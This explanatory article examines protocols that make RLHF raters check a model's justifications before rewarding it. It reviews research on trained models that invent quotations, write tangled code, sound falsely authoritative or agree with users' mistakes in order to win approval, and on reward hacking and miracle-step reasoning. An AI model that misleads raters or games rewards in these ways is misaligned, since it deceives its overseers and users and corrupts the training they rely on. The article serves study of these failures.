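# Checking an AI's Justifications Before Rewarding Them: How Rater Protocols Work and What They Cost

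## What does it mean to verify a justification before rewarding it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers adopted it because good behaviour in a language model is hard to write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes asking people, called raters, to compare outputs and then inferring the scoring rule from their choices. Along with an answer, raters often see a justification, meaning the reasons, evidence or steps the model gives to support it. A rater who takes the justification on trust can reward a convincing but wrong answer. A verification protocol is a fixed procedure that makes raters check the justification before they score it. Checking takes raters' time, which costs money, so the practical question about any protocol is how many bad rewards it prevents for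 what it costs.

### From a rating to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used in three steps to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the main model answered prompts from another set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No contractor labelled anything in that step, so the reward model applied whatever it had learned from the rankings, including mistakes, thousands of times without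 anyone checking its scores.

The arithmetic behind the reward model is short. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, the usual version gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if raters picked a wrong answer with a fluent argument over a right answer with a clumsy one, training raises the wrong answer's score just as it would if that answer were right. Lambert adds that the "chosen" answer is often only the better of the two, so both may be wrong.

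Since 2022, it has become common for an AI judge, an AI system that does the rater's job, to supply the comparisons. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model when a program confirms its final answer. Lambert still considers human ratings valuable. Unchecked justifications are a problem for AI judges too, because they also read text meant to convince them.

### Three rewards that can come apart

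*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes true correctness, human approval and the reward model's score. Developers want true correctness, but what they can collect is human approval, usually from individuals working under time limits. The reward model's score is a cheap automatic stand-in for that approval, and it is the only one of the three that training directly optimizes.

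Their programming experiment illustrates the distinction. A program counted as truly correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average. Raters in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests of their own per program. To imitate such raters in training, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward predicted the raters' verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. Two raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

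So a reward can go wrong in two places. One is between the reward model and the raters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the main model drifts into regions where the reward model is inaccurate, so the score rises while real quality falls. A person would often notice, because these outputs tend to be visibly bad. Wen and colleagues cite a summariser that scored well on an automatic measure even though its text was barely readable.

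The second gap is between the raters' judgments and the truth. Checking the results doesn't help much here, because the people checking are the ones who made the mistake. Verification protocols address this gap. More ratings of the same kind would make the reward model match its raters more closely, but it would still reproduce the mistakes they make when good prose can fool them.

### How a justification earns reward by persuading

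Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a case that doesn't involve language. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched two-dimensional renderings of the scene. The hand instead moved between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object. The raters weren't careless, but the renderings didn't show depth, so the reward could depend only on how things looked.

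A written justification puts a rater in much the same position. The rater sees a claim and some reasons for it, but has to check to learn what the cited report contains or whether step four follows from step three. Casper and colleagues note that raters who are short of time or attention can miss problems even when all the information is available, and that companies often pay raters by the item, which encourages them to hurry. The model also writes the justification, so any habit of wording that raises approval without raising correctness, such as a confident tone or a precise-looking statistic, earns reward. Training then makes that habit more common, even without any intention to deceive.

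In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a trained model answered a two-choice question about a long passage on open-access journals. It chose the wrong answer and supported it with what looked like quotations, full of figures about national economies, that it had made up. The rater had the passage but only three minutes to use it, and agreed with the model, giving the statistics as a reason. The obvious check would have been to search the passage for the quoted words.

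How far this generalises has to be measured, and some writing on the subject claims more than has been measured. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters reward whatever looks like knowledge and that models therefore become confident bluffers, but it argues from incentives and offers no data of its own. Casper and colleagues make a more useful distinction between tractable problems, which better methods within RLHF could deal with, and fundamental ones, which RLHF can reduce but never fully remove. They class raters' mistakes from haste or boredom as tractable, and the fact that people can be misled as fundamental. If that is right, even a very good protocol will still reward some misleading justifications.

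### The answer and the reasoning are separate things to check

Checking a response can mean verifying the final answer or verifying the reasoning the model gives for it, and a response can pass one check but fail the other.

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example. Human annotators reviewed competition-style mathematics problems that a small model had answered correctly and found many solutions with faulty reasoning. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was carrying out an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In another 21 cases, the correct answer appeared after steps that did not lead to it, which the researchers call a miracle step. They then made the model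 answer without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against 63% of problems with the other faults, which suggests that the model was often recalling an answer and writing a derivation to fit it.

A checker that looks only at final answers approves all of these solutions. *PRIME* (2026), a test set for automatic checkers in mathematics and engineering, includes correct results with flawed derivations for this reason. In training, rewarding only the final answer also reinforces the flawed derivation. When Mang and colleagues based the reward on checking the whole derivation against a checklist written for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71%.

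Checking the reasoning has a limit too, because it can show a rater whether the reasons are good but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at successive points and recorded whether its answer changed. After training that rewarded only final answers, the answer barely depended on the reasoning in 18 of 40 tasks. In those tasks, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

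### Counting the mistakes

To see how good raters are, researchers compare their verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted judgements, for instance from experts with no time limit. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. Research papers usually call it the false positive rate. (Mang and colleagues use "false positive" for a correct answer with unsound reasoning, so the term needs watching.)

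Suppose raters judge 100 justifications, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. They approve 56 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, and each approval counts as one reward. Now suppose a protocol halves the number of wrong justifications approved, from 18 to 9, while the number of right ones approved stays at 56.

| Invented example | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Right justifications approved, of 70 | 56 | 56 |
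| Wrong justifications approved, of 30 | 18 | 9 |
| False approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| Share of all rewards that go to errors | 24% | 14% |

The last two rows use different denominators. The false approval rate is the share of the 30 wrong justifications that raters approve. The share of rewards that go to errors is calculated from all approvals (18 of 74, then 9 of 65), so it also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the same unchecked raters judged a harder batch, with 60 wrong justifications and 40 right ones, they would approve 36 wrong and 32 right. More than half of the rewards would then go to errors, even though the raters' false approval rate would be the same.

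The false approval rate can also fall without raters getting better at telling right justifications from wrong ones. Suppose a protocol only makes raters stricter, so that they approve half as many right justifications (28) and half as many wrong ones (9). The false approval rate drops to 30%, as in the table, but 24% of the rewards still go to errors. A fair test therefore needs right outputs as well as wrong ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses 96 incorrect and 84 correct answers to tell a change in strictness from a change in the ability to discriminate. It also includes empty and mismatched explanations as controls, which separate the effect of relevant-looking support from the effect of having any text at all.

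Checking also lowers throughput, the number of ratings completed per hour of rater time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unchecked rating takes three minutes and a checked one takes nine. Throughput falls from 20 an hour to just under 7, and the 100 justifications take 15 hours instead of 5. In those 15 hours, raters who don't check could judge 300 justifications, but 54 of the 222 they approved would be wrong, which is still 24%. Extra ratings do dilute random slips, especially if several raters judge the same item and the majority decides. They don't reduce systematic errors, which lean the same way each time and which persuasive justifications tend to produce.

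If the errors are random, the 24% matters less than one might think. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled training on pass-or-fail rewards and found that whether the model improves or gets worse depends on the approval rate for right outputs minus the approval rate for wrong ones. While this difference is positive, the model improves, and mistakes in the reward mostly slow training. In the invented example, the difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 without checking and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 with it. The training needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference, so the unchecked raters would require about five times as many steps as perfect ones, and the checked raters about twice as many. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for programming tasks. With 5% of right programs wrongly failed, raising the false approval rate from 5% to 50%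 lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, although most settings were tested with a single training run.

The assumption that every wrong output is equally likely to be approved can hide a problem. Suppose that 10 of the 30 wrong justifications are polished and 20 are clumsy, and that raters approve 9 of each kind, for the same total of 18. Raters still approve wrong justifications less often than right ones on average (60% against 80%), but they approve polished errors 90% of the time, so the model gets the most reward for producing those. A protocol that caught all nine of the approved clumsy errors and none of the polished ones would halve the false approval rate without changing that incentive, so which errors a protocol catches matters at least as much as how many.

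### Ways of making raters check

The protocols that researchers have tried fall into a handful of types.

- Raters may open the sources that a justification cites and judge whether each claim is supported, meaning that the source backs it. A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong.
- They may receive the ground truth, which is the correct answer as known independently of the output they are judging.
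- They may get more time, or tools such as a search engine or a way to run code.
- Someone else, often another AI system, may hand them a critique of the output, an opposing argument, or a checklist of points to look for.
- The developer may choose different raters, and pay for people with expert knowledge of the subject.

Answer keys, source checks and extra time help raters in different ways. An answer key shows whether the final answer is correct, but the rater must still judge the reasoning, and may well be less careful once the answer matches. Checking sources tests the evidence but can miss a bad inference from good evidence. Extra time helps only if the rater has some way to use it. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance for raters had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which raters are most likely to miss when a justification goes unchecked.

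## How often do raters approve convincing wrong answers, and does training make it worse?

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the most direct test of this question, raters approved 30% to 47% of the models' wrong outputs before RLHF and 48% to 70% afterwards. The researchers concluded that a standard training procedure had made the models better at misleading people. Other researchers have since found problems in the training code that make the procedure look much less standard, though the raters' mistakes are not in dispute.

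### False approval before and after training

On the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and tested each on ten arguments. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. Each rater could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the raters had to search for the relevant part. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

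For programming, the team kept ten of 20 recruits, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students who knew Python, after removing people who cheated with a chatbot or tested carelessly. These raters had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was correct and $1 for one that was wrong. Both groups probably took more care than usual, since Wen and colleagues point out that developers often rely on feedback from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on it.

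Each group judged outputs for 250 problems without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The reading task appears twice below because the team tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.

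| Task and source of the reward | False approval rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of problems. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed.

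The 58.5% error rate in the first row is worse than chance. The model picked the right one of two answers only about half the time, so an error rate that high implies that raters approved its wrong answers more often than its right ones. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, such a reward makes the AI worse.

Most raters made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few poor recruits don't explain the rise. This was true of 71% to 76% of the readers, depending on the reward model, and nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, their result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for the readers). The programmers didn't put in less effort on the trained model's programs either. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, but this is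 weak evidence of effort because they may have run out of time.

### How the wrong outputs won approval

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. Raters commented that some of the untrained model's invented quotations were nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's inventions fitted its claims. The trained model also picked out real sentences that seemed to favour its wrong answer, and a rater who looks those up will find them in the passage, word for word. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, making its errors easier to notice.

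In programming, raters tended to look first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of those. Its wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. The wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, raters caught the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3% of the full test set, because its tidy layout made the error easy to find. They accepted the trained model's wrong program, which passed only 26.8%.

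Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the detector did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

### Rewarding true correctness instead

To test whether the imperfect reward caused the rise in false approvals, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers on the reading task and programs that passed every test. Raters then judged a random 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness went up, and false approvals rose far less than they had under the imperfect rewards. On programming, raters' confidence also matched actual correctness more closely.

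The reading result is harder to interpret. The new reward didn't depend on the explanations, so they stayed unconvincing, and raters often answered that they were unsure. The study counts "unsure" as withholding approval, so the false approval rate is low partly because raters couldn't tell whether answers were right. The same uncertainty would have kept them from approving some right answers. Overall approval rose only slightly or even fell, although the answers had improved. Rewarding right answers removed the incentive to persuade, but it did not produce justifications that a person could use.

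### What the re-examination changes

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that they had planned to build on this experiment. When they repeated the training for the reading task, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before the model received it. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't tell a real quotation from an invented one. In most cases, then, neither model had the information to identify the right answer, but training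 could still improve how the argument sounded. A table in Wen and colleagues' appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the main model's inputs, so a reader could easily miss that the reward model never saw it.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. Llama 2, the original model, can't process texts that long, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the model had to reason before answering, and the reward model's instructions explained the marks showing which quotations matched the passage exactly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

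Because several things had changed at once, the researchers did one more run with the new model and prompts but with the passages cut or withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage does explain the rise to 72%, although the run can't separate the effect of the main model's access from that of the reward model's. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward score combined with falling accuracy. It disappeared even without full passages, so the newer model, the new prompts or both must have removed it. The researchers lacked the resources to find out which, because each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

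They also didn't repeat the human study. They defined hacking by accuracy and the reward model's score, neither of which measures whether an argument fools a person. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance could still have become more persuasive, and they wouldn't have detected it.

Two of the three original settings remain untested: the reading task with the task-specific reward model, and the programming task. The task-specific reward model never received the passage either, so the same objection applies to it. In the programming task, the experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward did depend on whether a program worked, though only on two easy tests, so the programming result looks like the more reliable of the two, even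 with only ten raters.

Wen's team replied that it had deliberately used a weak reward model, one that couldn't see the passage, to imitate supervision by real raters, who don't have time to check long sources. The team still described the result as unintended because it had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. It added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power that leading laboratories have for processing long texts.

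The point about supervision has some force, because a reward model without the source is a reasonable stand-in for raters who never open it, and verification protocols are meant to change what those raters do. Hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer is harder to justify, especially in a paper that presented its setup as standard practice. The experiment is better read as showing what can happen when a model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check the evidence against the source. How often commercial training meets those conditions is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. The false approval rates still hold, because they record how people judged particular texts, regardless of how a model came to write them.

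### Errors that sound confident

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) also provides evidence that raters tend to miss certain kinds of error. The researchers had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, marked each output for factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

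| Hidden instruction | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative outputs were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked the authoritative outputs wrong less than a third as often as the cautious ones. The crowdworkers' error rates ranked the three styles in the reverse order of the researchers', so a reward based on the crowdworkers' verdicts would favour the style with the most errors.

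The figures are rough. The researchers checked 300 outputs across five styles, about 60 for each, and they concede that their own verdicts are not strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap for authoritative text is too wide to come from these problems alone.

The instructions asked the crowdworkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. In a companion experiment, workers from the same platform were clearly paying attention, since more than 97% of the time they gave a lower score to a response that belonged to a different prompt. Looking facts up takes more effort than noticing a mismatch, and the instruction alone evidently didn't get enough people to do it well.

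A confident tone also raised overall ratings. Separate groups scored the outputs for quality and for assertiveness, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.68, possibly in part because better text sounds more assured. Hosking and colleagues also found that a factual error lowered a response's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

### Errors that agree with the user

Raters can also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe, even when the users are mistaken. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 qualities, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response the crowdworkers chose. Matching the user's views was consistently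 among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no quality changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

Their second test, which used 266 common misconceptions, is closer to the problem of convincing justifications. For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 replies that agreed with it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when the correction included an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still came out ahead 45% of the time. Much of the reward therefore depended on whether a reply had a well-written explanation.

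Similarly, crowdworkers mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A liking for flattery can't fully explain this, because the replies addressed someone else. The workers had no internet access, so they had to judge the replies by their own knowledge and the quality of the argument.

A newer and larger analysis suggests that the general bias towards agreement is small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, which Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection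 from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was warranted.

These averages combine very different results. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters disfavoured it by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to procedure, including who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are instructed to judge. Chatbot Arena also supplied the data for Wen and colleagues' general reward model.

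### When training amplifies a bias

A small bias in the ratings can still grow large in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Take a question on which the user is mistaken. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers agree with the mistake, and that each of these scores d points more than each answer that corrects it. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

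p′ = p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p),

where β stands for how hard training pushes towards high reward. With invented figures of p = 20% and a lead of one point, the share rises to 40% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 3. If the correcting answers have the one-point lead instead, the share falls to 8% at β = 1. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake to begin with has little for training to amplify.

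Because an answer's weight in training grows exponentially with its score, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can outweigh many ordinary ones. Strong optimization can then increase sycophancy even on questions where answers that correct the user score better on average. This is another reason for a protocol to catch the most polished errors.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and wrote prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more replies,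 the one they kept was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

So optimising for ratings can make sycophancy worse on some questions and better on others. This fits the mixed results Sharma and colleagues had reported for Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down.

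Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because these raters tend to favour replies that share their misconceptions. They did not test this, and figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues only partly support it. On invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's users, who write their own prompts, and 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged as if they had written the requests. Across all claims, however, the crowdworkers had the larger gap.

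## What does checking the cited sources catch, and what does it miss?

Hosking and colleagues told raters to look facts up, but that evidently isn't enough. Under a source-checking protocol, raters only decide whether the evidence the model cites supports each claim. This catches invented quotations and claims that go further than their sources. It misses false claims that the cited sources support, and it rewards a model for finding evidence that looks convincing.

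### WebGPT's seven-step comparison

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. The model copied extracts from the pages it visited and then wrote an answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team collected about 21,500 comparisons, each between two answers to the same question with their extracts. Raters followed seven steps:

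1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or the model shouldn't answer it.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark every claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
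7. Give a final rating for overall usefulness, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

The instructions gave raters a rough order of priority for the final rating, with unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the core question. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. They expected ratings to be more accurate and consistent if raters only judged whether claims were supported, because claims can be technical or vague, while developers can write a clear procedure for comparing a claim with a text. However, a rater who shares a popular misconception could accept it as common knowledge without any source.

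A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours. Most of the contractors had a degree, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. Two raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time. Both figures count half an agreement when one person chose a tie and the other had a preference, so guessing would score about 50%.

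For most of the project, raters had to complete all seven steps in only 10% of comparisons. In the other 90%, only the final rating was required. A complete check therefore probably takes longer than 10 minutes, but Nakano and colleagues don't report its time separately.

Training used only the final rating and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. The team also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy at predicting which answer a rater preferred. The marking may still have been useful, because checking an answer claim by claim could change which answer the rater chooses. The final rating would then already contain much of what the marks could add.

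The best WebGPT model wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred these answers to ones people had written using the same browser. It is less clear how many false statements got through. The team believed WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 but didn't test this directly, because raters had trouble spotting subtle inventions. The remaining mistakes were typically made when paraphrasing a source or combining several.

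### GopherCite's exact quotations

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, used software for part of the checking. They built GopherCite at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It backed each answer with one quotation from a page found by Google Search. While the model was writing the quotation, the software blocked any word that would depart from the retrieved documents. This restriction stops a model from making up statistics and putting them in quotation marks, as Wen and colleagues' model did.

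Raters then judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply to the question ("plausible") and, separately, whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true ("supported"). They could not mark an answer as supported if they needed any further information or happened to know that the answer was false.

The judgements of plausibility and support catch different faults. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that included this claim. Raters marked the answer as supported but implausible because it didn't explain why. When asked for the date of an event in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact day in 1977 and quoted lines that contained no date. Raters marked that answer as plausible but unsupported.

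The table shows how often the best version passed both tests. GopherCite could also decline a question when the reward model gave its answer a low score.

| Type of question | Passed both tests, answering everything | Passed both tests, declining about 30% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (115) | 80% | Over 90% |
| Requests for an explanation, from ELI5 (121) | 67% | Over 80% |

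One of the baselines also tests whether raters used the evidence. The team took reference answers to the short factual questions and changed only the quotation. When the quotation was the paragraph that human annotators had originally chosen as evidence, 83.5% of the answers passed. When it was a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article, 3.5% passed, so raters rarely accepted a reference answer with an unrelated quotation. When it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, 51.3% passed, but some of those sentences would have supported the answer, so this figure doesn't show how often similar wording misled raters.

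Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 of 100 crowdworkers qualified.

Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind used the support judgements in training. Its reward model learned to predict whether raters would find an answer both supported and plausible, as well as which answer they would prefer. The team added about 5,800 artificial comparisons made from a fact-checking dataset. Some compared an answer that had a real supporting quotation with the same answer and a random quotation. The reward model was given the quotation, as the raters were, but not the document it came from, so it could not detect when the document's next paragraph retracted the quoted claim.

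Most current models can quote exactly without special software. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Eleven of the models did so for over 90% of their claims. But the quotations often didn't fully support the claims. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that they fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support for any model was 78.3%.

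Almost all of the Claude Opus 5 claims that lacked full support were partly supported. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that the model had read for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the failed claims therefore had backing in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of it. A rater who sees only the quotation must either reject such a claim, which penalises a sound answer, or assume that the missing part is fine, which is the habit the protocol is meant to break.

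### One claim under the check

In an invented example, a user asks whether standing desks help with back pain. The model answers that they halve it within a month and quotes a web page: "participants reported 50% less back pain after four weeks." The rater breaks the claim into parts. The quotation matches the size and timing of the effect but doesn't quite establish that the desks caused the improvement. A strict rater would mark the claim as partially supported, but many would accept it.

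Whether they should depends on things that the quotation may not reveal.

| What is wrong with the evidence | Would a source check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The page doesn't contain the quoted words | Yes, and software can do it |
| The original sentence begins "Some participants", and the quotation leaves out "Some" | Only if the rater sees the whole sentence |
| The page belongs to a company that sells the desks | Possibly in WebGPT, where raters judged each source's trustworthiness; less likely in GopherCite, which hid web addresses |
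| The trial had no comparison group | Only if the rater reads about the trial itself |
| Two larger trials found no effect | No, because neither procedure asked raters to look for other evidence |

The check is meant to catch the first two faults, which concern whether the source backs the claim. The last two concern whether the claim is true, so a rater could follow either procedure perfectly and still reward the answer despite them.

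### Why supported answers can be false

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw its answers with their quotations judged 59.3% both supported and plausible. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without the quotations but with a list of known correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful.

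These figures set a lower limit on the false approval rate. Even if all the truthful answers were among the 59.3% that passed the support check, false answers that passed would still make up 36.9% of the total. Since 77.6% of all answers were false, the check approved at least about 48% of the false ones. The test is harsh because its questions invite errors and its raters came from a wider pool than the screened group that judged the short factual questions. Still, both percentages describe the same set of answers, and more than half of those that passed the check were false.

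Some of the false answers that raters approved were close to jokes. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true. Their instructions were to mark known falsehoods as unsupported, so clearer examples during training might fix this part of the problem.

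A more persistent problem is that people rarely write articles stating obvious truths. A model that has to quote a source can find support for the slogan that Red Bull gives people wings, but none for the fact that it doesn't. The method works better when someone has debunked a myth. When asked how much of their brain people use, GopherCite found an article rejecting the myth that they use only 10% and answered correctly.

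Unreliable sources are a more ordinary cause. WebGPT once answered, based on a poor website, that the power of thought can make a wish come true. OpenAI's raters had to judge whether a reference was trustworthy, but DeepMind told its raters that every quotation came from Wikipedia and that they should assume Wikipedia is always correct, although GopherCite often quoted other sites. Menick and colleagues considered a list of approved sources but thought it wouldn't be enough, since even Wikipedia has errors and no list could cover every subject.

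Selective quotation is harder to catch because the source can be respectable, the quotation exact, and the claim supported by it. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A model can also present one side of an unresolved dispute as settled. To catch either problem, the rater would have to know what the model left out, and a rule against outside research makes that unlikely.

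A strict rule that the cited source must support the claim will also reject some true answers. A short quotation can't show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, because that would take a list of every president's occupations. Claims that combine several sources, or that count things across a large collection, are similarly hard to support with a short quotation. The rule probably also nudges models towards claims that somebody has already put in a single sentence.

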